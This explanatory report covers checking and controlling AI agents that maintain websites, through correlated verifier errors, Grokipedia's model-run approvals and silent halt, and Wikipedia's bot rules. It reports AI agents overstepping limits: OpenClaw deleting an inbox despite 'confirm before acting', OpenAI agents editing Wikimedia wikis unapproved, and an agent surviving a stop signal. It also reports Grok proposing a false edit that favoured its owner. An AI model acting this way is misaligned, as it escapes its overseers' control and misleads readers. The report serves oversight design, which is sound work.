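The figure of 0.8% depends on the checker's mistakes being unrelated to the drafter's. Suppose instead that the checker misses half the false drafts entirely, perhaps because both models misread the same kind of price table. That half is 2% of all drafts. The checker also misses 20% of the other half, which is another 0.4%, so 2.4% get through, three times as many as before. The checker still raises 48 false alarms but catches only 16 errors.

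More checks of the same kind would barely help. A second checker with independent errors would cut the original 0.8% to 0.16%, but if it shared the blind spot, at least 2% would still get through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proves that this limit holds for any number of checks. It also cites a test in which 14 open models failed to catch an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Assuming that half the errors are shared is therefore not especially pessimistic for a model that reviews its own drafts.

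Using a different model should help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If two checkers accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and up to 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured error correlations among 15 open models, using simple classifiers that derive a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce shared errors only from about 2.9% to 2.2%. In the paper's data, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%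 with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Their study also describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. Both checkers assess a claim and its opposite, such as "the museum closes before 20:00 on Thursdays" and "the museum closes at 20:00 or later on Thursdays". If both accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, the test can't distinguish them from two checkers that are right.

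Large panels have the same weakness. With $n$ checkers and an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives 2.2 for a panel of nine, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test on product data, 21 checkers were worth about 2.6 votes. At that panel's correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three. The panel still did better than any single member, so the extra votes weren't useless.

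There is some evidence for using different models to check the same content. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Even that may be more than chance would produce. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors, two unrelated checkers that were each wrong 20% of the time would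 overlap by only 11%.

Checking a revision against the museum's ticketing system is more likely to be an independent test than checking it with any second model, because no language model produced the ticketing record.

### Would more agents make the pipeline safer?

Some developers divide a pipeline among several agents and have them review each other's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent. In one task, each team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose what to give up. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model,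 and each coder handled one part of the program.

The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had found it. In a statistical analysis, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The coders mostly kept to their own parts, which is sensible for each of them but leaves nobody checking the whole program.

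Review did not reliably close the gap, whether it came from an assigned reviewer, the other coders, or the manager, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two models somewhat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better for most models, and the most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In a second task, building a news recommender, that combination brought most teams within a few points of a single agent, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

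A content pipeline can easily divide work the same way, with one agent searching, another editing and a third testing links. Each can do its part correctly while no agent compares the finished page with the staff notice. The study suggests making one agent responsible for the whole page and letting it stop publication. The evidence is indirect, because the tasks measured a choice between conflicting goals rather than false sentences, and all the models were Claude. A lead agent that runs on the drafter's model would also miss the same kinds of errors, so naming one makes the check more likely to happen but no better at finding errors.

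### Omissions, emphasis and disputed facts

Checks are strongest where a program can compare the revision with something outside the model. It can request a link, look up a closing time in the ticketing system, or run a code sample from a manual and compare the output. The program still has to compare the right thing, because finding "€4" on the operator's page doesn't show whether the price is per hour or per day.

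Disputed cases are much harder. When Leung and colleagues' labelling models disagreed about factual support, individual models matched the human verdict on only 43% to 67% of 115 such decisions. Sometimes people haven't agreed on the standard either. Kim and colleagues' ranking of checkers changed depending on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counted as a hallucination.

Checking sentences one at a time does not catch a page that misleads through emphasis. For example, a page might put the weekday parking charge in its heading and the higher weekend charge in the last line, with a correct citation for each.

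Omissions are harder still to catch, because the checker has no sentence to test. Scoring can also hide them. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for legal research reports, gives a citation with a "minor omission" the same score as a fully consistent one. A pipeline could instead list every fact in the staff notice and look for each one on the page. But this check would raise many false alarms, because a good update often leaves things out on purpose, as most of those in Logan and colleagues' Wikipedia data did. If the notice adds that the car park no longer takes cash, someone still has to decide whether visitors need to know.

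## Approval of edits by people or by a model

At the museum, the web editor could make that decision by reading each draft and publishing or rejecting it, or the museum could leave it to a model. Two encyclopedias have tried these approaches on a much larger scale. A language model decides on every proposed change to Grokipedia, while people write and review Wikipedia's articles and are responsible for any bots they run.

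### Grokipedia's approval process

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles generated by its Grok model. Grok copied much of the text from Wikipedia. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), a full-scale comparison of the two encyclopedias, the Grokipedia articles that carry Wikipedia's free licence were on average 90% similar to the originals.

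At first, readers couldn't edit Grokipedia. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* explains that version 0.2 let them highlight a passage, describe a correction and add sources. Grok then approved or rejected the suggestion. Its decisions could depend on phrasing, and in one case it rejected a suggestion but later accepted a similar one in different words. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, Savage (2026) quotes an experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions and described the process as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind.

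Grok also began to send suggestions to itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that the model's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and grew to more than three quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two thirds of them, compared with 70% of those from people.

Some of Grok's rejections look like sensible editing. When the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her article, then rejected it as a minor personal conflict. But on 31 January 2026, one day after a new batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was released, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, although they had mentioned him several times.

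Grok rejects one third of edits, so the approval step has some effect, but the rate doesn't show whether Grok rejects the right ones. Grok is also a weak check on these drafts because it wrote them.

Approval by a model is attractive because it is fast. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. A later sample of only some of the site's pages contained 225,496 suggestions. A person who spent three minutes on each would need about 11,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work.

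### The pipeline stops

That sample comes from DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, an investigation published by the legal and security site Lawfare on 5 August. The researchers had noticed suggested edits waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an uncontroversial edit saying that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested the same update, and their suggestions were still waiting too. Gil (2026), in *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?*, noted that the SpaceX article still described the share offering as upcoming.

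DiResta and Robertson then looked at 34,519 pages that had at least one suggestion and found no acceptances or rejections from the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day they were submitted, and every later suggestion was still "in review". Suggestions had stalled on a second-division football club's page just as they had on the largest political articles, so the topic probably wasn't the cause.

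The queue could have frozen while Grok went on rewriting articles by some other route. To test this, the researchers checked the Wayback Machine. About 480 pages had copies from both before and after 24 April, and the body text hadn't changed in any of them.

A large number of bad suggestions doesn't explain the halt either. Suggestions tagged as factual updates made up 97% of the total, and before the halt, Grokipedia had approved or implemented 76.5% of them. The tag only describes the kind of suggestion, so some of those updates could still have been false. The researchers couldn't tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

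There had been earlier signs of trouble. The public feed of edits was working on 12 January but returned an error by 5 March. Grok's own suggestions, which made up 57.8% of the sample, stopped in stages between March and mid-April. The backlog also seems too large for the halt alone to explain. Readers were still submitting about 216 suggestions a week, which would add up to some 3,200 between the halt and the investigation, but 13,002 were waiting. Unless the weekly rate and the backlog cover different pages, most of the backlog must be older than the halt, and Grok was leaving suggestions undecided while it still seemed to be working.

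The public log was also unreliable. Each suggestion was linked to a highlighted passage, and a mass rewrite on 14 March apparently broke many of these links. The software then relabelled accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive shows ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. The site now shows nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. Anyone calculating Grok's acceptance rate from the live log would therefore get the wrong figure.

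Grokipedia resumed updates in late September. Монахова names the articles on Barack Obama and Musk as two that Grok had already rechecked (*Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, on the Russian business site RB.RU, 30 September).

### Why a halt is easy to miss

When an agent publishes a false sentence, someone may notice the new text. If the agent stops running, every page stays the same, just as it would if the agent had checked it and found nothing to change. Readers who know that a program maintains the site have some reason to trust an unchanged page more than an old page on an abandoned blog.

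The damage grows the longer an agent is stopped. In the earlier example, a thousand museum pages list closing times that each change twice a year on average. If their agent stopped for 103 days, the time between Grokipedia's halt and the Lawfare article, about 430 of those pages would be wrong by the end.

Other AI systems can pass outdated text on. A person who reads in a chatbot's answer that SpaceX is about to go public can't see the stalled queue of edits behind that claim. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the search-data company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That was only 1.4% of Wikipedia's total of about 25 million. The count predates the halt, so it doesn't show how often assistants repeated frozen text.

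A museum can easily detect a halt if its software records every completed check, including those that led to no edit, and alerts the editor when a night passes without a completed check. The alert should come from a separate program, because an agent that has stopped can't send one. The researchers' SpaceX suggestion points to a second test, in which the editor could put a harmless change in a staff notice once a week and see whether the agent proposes the matching edit.

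### Grokipedia's errors and strengths

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked Grokipedia's article about himself in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). He found 32 errors in 5,600 words, or one in every 175 words. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors.

Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College, so removing these would have left 25 errors. One person's reading of one biography can't give an error rate for six million articles, but Adair could spot mistakes that an ordinary reviewer would have had to research one by one.

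The second article merged Bill Adair with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. According to Grokipedia, Adair spent 19 years in the minor leagues, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox, then went to university and won a Pulitzer Prize. Many of the article's sentences are true of one Bill Adair or the other, so a checker that compared each sentence with its source could approve them without noticing that the article describes two people. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

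Adair also found that Grok was good at locating details on obscure websites and that its articles added context that Wikipedia often lacks. The Wikipedia article about him was accurate but dwelt on trivial events, underplayed bigger ones and contained no criticism of his work. He argues that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI to find such gaps, which differs from letting it approve the text.

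*What did Elon change?*, one of the larger studies of the sources Grokipedia cites, found that its articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, but that a smaller share of those sources was reliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but a human editor would probably have removed them immediately.

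*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on Wikipedia's most-revised subjects and, in September 2026, another 200 pairs on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. In both sets, Grokipedia cited fewer sources per 1,000 words and gave a smaller share of its citations to news and to scholarship. *What did Elon change?* had also found that Grokipedia relied less on news than Wikipedia does, but that it relied more on academic sources. The different samples may account for this disagreement, and heavily revised subjects are hardly typical.

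Neither study measured how many sentences were true. Smaller reviews suggest how weak sources lead to errors. In November 2025, PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new text often had no reference, had one that didn't support it, or was misleading. In an early review titled *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Sanger traced several inaccuracies to bad sources that a person might have questioned.

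Grokipedia's original entry on Renée DiResta said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta calls this a hallucination, but she also traces it to a person who had made the claim, so Grok had accurately copied a false claim.

### Wikipedia's rules on bots and AI text

Most Wikipedia edits appear at once, and other people review them afterwards. The main exceptions are pages under special protection, where changes by new or unregistered editors may wait for a reviewer. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every change, including the account that made it, and provides a discussion page where people can argue about it. Anyone who finds an error can usually fix it or restore an earlier version.

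On the English Wikipedia, a bot's operator has to disclose the bot, describe its task, run it from a separate account and get advance approval from a group of experienced volunteers, usually after a trial. The operator remains responsible for its edits, and an administrator can block the bot if it malfunctions. Gildersleve (2025) observes in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* that editors accept simple bots under careful control but resist generative AI.

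That difference makes sense because the volunteers approve a kind of edit, which the bot may then make thousands of times. A trial of 50 edits is good evidence of how a bot with fixed rules will handle the next 5,000, but much weaker evidence for a language model.

The English Wikipedia's rules on AI text have become stricter. In August 2025, its editors made it possible to delete a page without the usual discussion if it was clearly machine-generated and no person had properly reviewed it. Signs of this include invented references and leftover remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. Since March 2026, a guideline has prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for basic copy-editing suggestions on an editor's own writing and for translation under separate conditions. An unattended agent that rewrote articles would therefore be subject to both the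 rules for bots and those for generated text.

DiResta and Robertson sum up the policy as blocking AI submissions, "for better or worse". One drawback is that Wikipedia misses some of the obscure but useful details that Adair found on Grokipedia. The rules also can't guarantee that anyone is checking a given page. A mistake on a page with few visitors may survive for years under human editors too, and a request on its discussion page may go unanswered. Readers can at least see the date of the last edit and the unanswered request, and can usually correct the mistake themselves.

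Grokipedia depended on a few volunteers as well. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, 13 users had submitted 42.6% of the suggestions from people, and the most active had sent more than 8,000. When the model stopped approving edits, none of these users could approve them instead. One reported that somebody at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would be fixed.

### What a human approver can catch

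A person's main advantage over a second model is access to information other than the text that misled the agent. The museum's web editor may remember from a meeting that the director settled on 18:00, although the staff notice says 19:00. The editor can also check with the car park by phone.

An editor who only reads the draft can miss a factual error, because "Parking next door costs €4 an hour" looks as plausible as the same sentence with €5. Editors can approve fluent text whether or not it is accurate, so the high acceptance rate for WiNELL's proposals doesn't show how many false ones the editors would have caught.

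The design of the approval screen affects how easily an editor can check a change. When the screen shows the whole revised page, the editor has to find the change before judging it. Showing the diff next to the source passage lets the editor confirm in a few seconds that a price of €5 matches the source, and notice that the edit left out the words "on weekdays".

Psychologists have long found, in studies modelled on baggage screening and medical scans, that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. An editor who has approved 200 good drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. A more accurate agent publishes fewer errors overall, but its human approver may catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes.

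The museum can measure how many errors its editor catches by putting known errors into the approval queue, with software that prevents their publication. If it plants 20 errors over a month and the editor catches 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, although with so few errors the true rate could easily be 10 or 20 points higher or lower. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to real scans. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, because an editor who catches a closing time of 47:00 may still miss one of 19:00 that should be 18:00.

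### When approvals pile up

Suppose a group of museums runs an agent that drafts 60 revisions a day, and one editor needs ten minutes to check each draft against its source. The editor can check 36 drafts in a six-hour day, so the queue grows by 24 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 480 drafts, which would take the editor more than 13 days to check. Some of those drafts will be out of date before anyone reads them.

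The editor can keep up by spending six minutes on each draft instead of ten. This hurried approval is harder to detect than a backlog because the queue stays short, every revision has a person's approval, and the log looks the same as if the editor had checked everything properly. If the pipeline instead publishes any draft that has waited two days, then in the busiest weeks it publishes drafts that no one has checked.

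Automated checks can reduce the number of drafts an editor reads. In the example from the previous section, a checker flagged 80 of 1,000 drafts, and 32 of those were false. An editor who reads only the flagged drafts finds an error in two of every five, and staying alert is far easier at that rate than at four in a hundred, the rate among all drafts. But nobody reads the other 920, eight of which are false. Reading those too would take the editor another 153 hours at ten minutes each.

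### Review by risk and by sample

An editor with limited time can also choose drafts by the harm they might do. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is false, $c$ the harm if it is published, $d$ the chance that the editor would catch the error, and $t$ the time the check takes. The expected harm prevented per minute of review is

$$\frac{p\,c\,d}{t},$$

and the editor should start with the drafts for which it is highest.

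The table shows invented data for a week with 200 drafts. Harm is scored in arbitrary points, with 1 for a broken link and 20 for wrong information about step-free access, which could leave a wheelchair user stranded at the entrance.

| Kind of edit | Drafts | Chance of being false | Harm if false | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access information | 20 | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| Hours and prices | 30 | 4% | 10 | 12 |
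| Exhibition descriptions | 50 | 6% | 2 | 6 |
| Links and spelling | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the editor can read 50 drafts and catches 80% of the errors in them. Reading 50 at random would prevent 7.8 of the 39 points of expected harm. Reading all the drafts on access, hours and prices instead would prevent 25.6. Exhibition descriptions are the most likely to be false here, but they rank third because a wrong sentence about a painting does less damage than a wrong opening time.

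The ranking depends on accurate labels. An agent that classifies its own drafts may label a changed lift width as "spelling", and then nobody will read the draft. Code can assign some risk levels more reliably, for instance by sending the editor every draft that changes a number or removes the word "not". The chance $d$ also varies, since an editor at a desk can't confirm the width of a lift door. A draft about that width should go to someone who can measure it.

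Random sampling covers the drafts that the ranking leaves out. If the editor reads $n$ of them and a share $p$ is false, the chance of drawing at least one false draft is about

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the editor reads ten of the 100 link and spelling edits each week. If 1% of the edits are false, the sample will contain an error in only about one week in ten. If a software update breaks the agent and 20% become false, the sample will contain an error in about nine weeks in ten. Sampling can therefore reveal a serious failure, but it will miss most individual mistakes. The sample should also include some cases where the agent decided to change nothing, since those never enter the approval queue.

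### RAID: one correction, many proposed edits

Editors also lose time correcting the same mistake on page after page. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RAID, a system that takes one correction and proposes the related ones. The team built it at Bosch for a dictionary of semiconductor tests, whose names combine many abbreviations. A language model had written the first descriptions, and some were wrong.

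In their example, an expert corrects the description of one test, where the model had taken XREG to mean "cross-reference register" instead of "cross routing register". RAID compares the old and new descriptions and infers that the abbreviation itself has the wrong definition. It proposes a new definition and, once the expert approves it, displays a search for every other test that uses XREG. After the expert runs the search, RAID drafts new descriptions for the tests found, and the expert accepts or rejects them. Guo and colleagues borrowed this stepwise design from research on interfaces that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's advice.

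A test of RAID's inference and search used a public list of drug names and 240 simulated corrections, with no person involved. A third of the corrections only changed the wording and didn't need to spread to other entries. RAID, running on GPT-5 mini, classified 239 of the 240 correctly. For the 159 corrections it spread, it found all 2,744 affected entries, about 17 per correction.

It also retrieved 139 entries that it should have left alone, all from six corrections. The search matched parts of words, so a correction to the drug tretinoin also brought up 43 entries for isotretinoin, a different drug. RAID then rewrote 42 of those, although their descriptions were already right. The step that drafts new descriptions can skip entries that don't need changing, but it skipped all the wrongly retrieved entries for only one of the six corrections. The other five led to 115 false revisions in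 total.

The paper's overall precision for the search, 98.6%, is apparently an average over corrections, because the counts for all entries together give about 95%. The difference matters to an approver because most corrections produce a clean list of proposals, which encourages the expert to accept the whole list, but one produces dozens of errors at once. A museum could have the same problem if a correction about "the café" were also applied to "the café across the square".

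Four semiconductor experts also tried the system on Bosch's own data. They rated its guesses about their intentions 4 out of 5 on average, but found that reading the proposals one by one took a lot of time, even when they were correct. They worried before clicking "apply" about how far a change would reach, which the interface did little to show. The study didn't measure how many bad proposals the experts would have accepted.

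RAID reduces the work of writing corrections more than the work of approving them. At 17 proposals per correction, an expert who makes ten corrections in a morning has about 170 proposals to read. Grouping the list by drug name would help, since an expert could then reject all 43 isotretinoin entries in one step.

Ordinary web pages are a harder case because they have nothing like the table in Bosch's dictionary that lists which tests contain each abbreviation. A museum's website, for example, doesn't record which sentences depend on the parking charge. Guo and colleagues suggest that software could first extract such connections from documents and store them as a graph, but they haven't tested RAID this way. If the software missed a connection, the old parking charge would stay on a page.

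## Write permissions, staged changes and reversal

Some false revisions will get past both the automated checks and the editor. The harm they do depends on how much the agent can change, how long the false text stays up and whether anyone can restore the previous text.

Official advice on agents now emphasises these limits. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced guidance written with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, the agencies recommend prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency until methods for testing agents mature.

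### Permissions and instructions

The museum could write "edit only the visitor page" into the agent's saved instruction, but the model might not follow it. Willison (2026) reproduces a user's account of telling OpenClaw, an agent program, to "confirm before acting" and then watching it delete the contents of their inbox.

A permission is more reliable because software outside the model enforces it. If the agent logs in with an account that can edit only the visitor page and the page for school groups, the website will reject edits to any other page, whatever the model outputs. The agencies recommend giving each agent the narrowest permissions its task needs and preventing the agent from changing them. They also warn against checking permissions only when a run starts. With only that check, a run that started at 2:00 a.m. could keep publishing after the web editor withdrew the agent's access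 at 2:10.

The guidance illustrates the danger of broad access with an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in the file system. When someone asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow it to.

A content agent should not be able to edit its sources, just as it should not be able to edit its logs. If the museum's agent could edit staff notices, it might resolve a mismatch by changing the notice to 21:00 instead of correcting the page, and every later comparison of the two would then pass. With read-only access, it can still misread the notice, but someone else can check the original. Similarly, an agent that can't edit the harness's record of its tool calls may still write a false summary of its work, but the editor can check the summary against the record.

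The agencies also suggest separate roles for reading and acting. At the museum, one agent could search the web but not publish, while another edited pages without visiting outside websites. An error by the searching agent could not directly damage a page, but a false €2 parking charge could still reach the page if the editing agent accepted it.

Permission to edit a web page normally covers everything on it. An agent allowed to update the parking charge on a museum's page could also change the listed width of the lift door. If the website stores the charge in its own field, the museum can limit the agent to that field, so its mistakes on that page can affect only the charge.

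### One wiki agent's rules

Wen and Ku published the rules for the agent that maintains the wiki in their Qing Claw system. Four of the rules limit what the agent reads or writes.

| Rule | What it contains | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never modify the raw sources | The agent can't alter or delete the evidence | Misread sources, and sources that are themselves wrong |
| Make at most eight writes per task | One bad task can damage only a few files | The amount of damage in each file, and damage over many tasks |
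| Retry a failed write at most three times | A broken connection can't cause an endless loop | False text that the agent saves successfully |
| Skip any source file already on the list of processed files | The agent doesn't keep rewriting pages from the same source | An error made on the first reading |

The eight writes consist of one source summary, one update to the index, one update to the list of processed files, and five pages on people, things or concepts. The cap limits the number of writes but not their size. To add a fact to an existing page, the agent reads the page, merges in the fact and overwrites the whole file, so a single write can cause the kinds of damage that rewriting does.

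A cap on writes per task doesn't limit the total across many tasks. Wen and Ku's 30-day projection assumes ten questions a day and produces a wiki of about 270 pages. If each question counts as a task, a cap of eight writes per task allows 80 writes a day, so the agent could overwrite the entire wiki in four days. A second cap, per day or per week, would limit the total.

Wen and Ku put these rules in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, so the model has to count its own writes. In their experiment, the agent wrote eight pages on people, things and concepts from one manual, which was three over the cap unless the job ran as several tasks. A harness could enforce the limit by counting write calls and refusing the ninth.

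Retrying an edit can duplicate content. The connection may drop after a website saves an edit but before it confirms the save, so the agent treats the edit as failed and tries again. This does no harm if the edit overwrites the page with the same text, but if it adds a closure notice to the end of the page, readers will see the notice twice.

The museum could also cap the size of each edit. For example, the software could automatically publish revisions that change fewer than 20 words and send larger ones to the editor. This would stop an agent from deleting half the page while updating a price, but a small error, such as changing 18:00 to 19:00, could still be published.

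### Unapproved edits on Wikimedia's wikis

Wikipedia requires bots to have advance approval, but this rule is closer to an instruction than a permission, because the site's software accepts most edits from anyone. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported edits to its wikis by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Nobody had sought approval for them.

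In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation said the edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers". Almost all were tests in sandboxes, areas that wikis set aside for experiments. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

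The findings show that agents can save edits on a site without going through its approval process and that the site's owner may not notice, but they don't show that agents put false statements in front of Wikipedia's readers. Muncaster (2026) explains in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that the Foundation began looking only after reading reports of similar activity elsewhere. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, said it had been difficult to investigate the activity and work out who was behind it.

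OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. In September, the company had acknowledged that its agents had used other wikis as message boards, and had said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The day after the Foundation's statement, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company would disclose further cases of its models acting without permission, none of them as severe as those already public.

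The Foundation wants AI companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify. The museum can make its own agent identifiable by giving it a separate account, so that the editor can list everything the agent has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys, and OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it uses to run its own persistent agents.

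### Staging

A sandbox keeps test edits away from readers, and *staging* does the same for real revisions until a person or a program approves them. The editor can open the staged page as it will appear, follow its links and check whether a new row has broken the price table.

Staging also lets the museum publish related changes together. If the parking charge appears on two pages, the software can hold both revisions until both are ready, so readers don't find €5 on the visitor page and €4 on the page for school groups.

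Publishing a staged revision can erase edits made to the live page while the revision was waiting. If the software rejects revisions based on an outdated copy, the agent has to fetch the page again and redo the edit.

### How many people see an error

Suppose a page gets $V$ views an hour, someone checks it every $T$ hours, and each check catches every error. If a new error is equally likely to appear at any time between two checks, it stays up for half the interval on average, so the expected number of views is

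$$E=\frac{VT}{2}.$$

If a page gets 500 views an hour and is reviewed weekly, an error stays up for 84 hours on average and gets 42,000 views. Checking the page every hour cuts the average to 250 views.

Few automatic checks catch everything, and a check that misses an error once will often miss it every time. Say the hourly check catches 80% of errors on its first attempt and never catches the other 20%, which stay up until the weekly review. The average is then

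$$0.8\times 250+0.2\times 42{,}000=8{,}600$$

views per error. Nearly all of these come from the errors that the hourly check misses. Running it every minute would reduce the total by only about 200 views, while raising its catch rate to 90% would nearly halve it.

An error on a page misleads only the readers who look at it. If one visitor in 50 looks at the parking charge, 42,000 views of a page with the wrong charge mislead at most 840 people.

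Staging also leaves existing errors online while their corrections wait for review. Suppose the agent makes 100 revisions to such pages and four are false. If all the revisions are published immediately and reviewed weekly, the four false ones will get 168,000 views in total. Holding every revision for a day would prevent those views if an editor caught all four. But if the other 96 revisions correct errors, the delay would give each error another 12,000 views, or about 1.15 million in total. On these assumptions, a delay of more than three and a half hours would add more views of wrong text than it prevents.

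The result is different if the museum knows about a change in advance. The notice about Thursday hours went up in October for a change on 1 November, so the editor could have held that revision for weeks without harming readers. The result also differs if the new error would do more damage than the old one, as with information about step-free access. The museum might therefore stage edits about step-free access until someone has checked them, but publish a corrected link immediately.

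### Version history and rollback

A *version history* stores every earlier state of a page, with the time of each change and the account that made it. *Rollback* uses this history to undo changes. The editor can restore an entire earlier version or reverse a single edit.

Restoring an earlier version of a page is simple but also removes any good edits made since. If the agent published a wrong price on Monday and the editor added a cloakroom notice on Tuesday, going back to Sunday's version removes both. Reversing only Monday's edit keeps the notice. The software can do this automatically if no later edit has changed the same passage.

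If nobody notices an error for months, the editor also has to find the last good version. Suppose someone measures the lift door and finds that the page gives the wrong width. If the page has had 32 versions since it was last known to be right, the editor can check the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This takes five checks, provided the width changed only once. A parking charge can change over time, so the same search works only if the editor knows what the charge was on each date.

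Restoring the page may not be enough, because the cause of the error remains. If the museum's agent misread a notice, it will find a mismatch again the next night and may repeat the reversed edit. The editor has to clarify the notice, correct the instruction or block the agent from that passage.

Wen and Ku's agent skips any file on its list of processed files. After a rollback of the wiki, it wouldn't reread a document it had misunderstood unless someone also removed that document from the list. The agent also registers important new pages in a separate memory index, so restoring the wiki without correcting the index would leave a reference to any false page registered there.

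The agencies' guidance recommends versioning the agent system itself, so that its operators can return it to an earlier state in which it behaved well. The museum would keep old copies of the saved instruction and record which model produced each edit. If errors started the night the museum switched models, the editor could go back to the old model and review everything written since.

### Automatic halts

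A halt stops the agent before it repeats an error across many pages. Suppose the museum's agent edits three pages a night on average. If the edits are independent, it will edit ten or more on only about one night in 900, so a halt at ten will rarely interrupt normal work. But real edits come in batches. A new season's prices might affect 20 pages at once, and the halt would then delay good updates until the editor released them. It also wouldn't stop an agent that published one wrong price every night.

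If the editor has to undo two of the agent's edits in a week, the software could send all further edits to staging. The agencies recommend this kind of automatic cut in permissions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. They also want agents by default to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

It has to be possible to halt the agent from outside it. The OpenClaw user in Willison's example couldn't stop the deletions from a phone and had to run to the computer. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a stop signal that apparently halted an AI agent on Wikipedia once but failed the second time. An editor found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code in between. Disabling the agent's account on the website would stop it from editing under that account, regardless of how its code handled stop signals.

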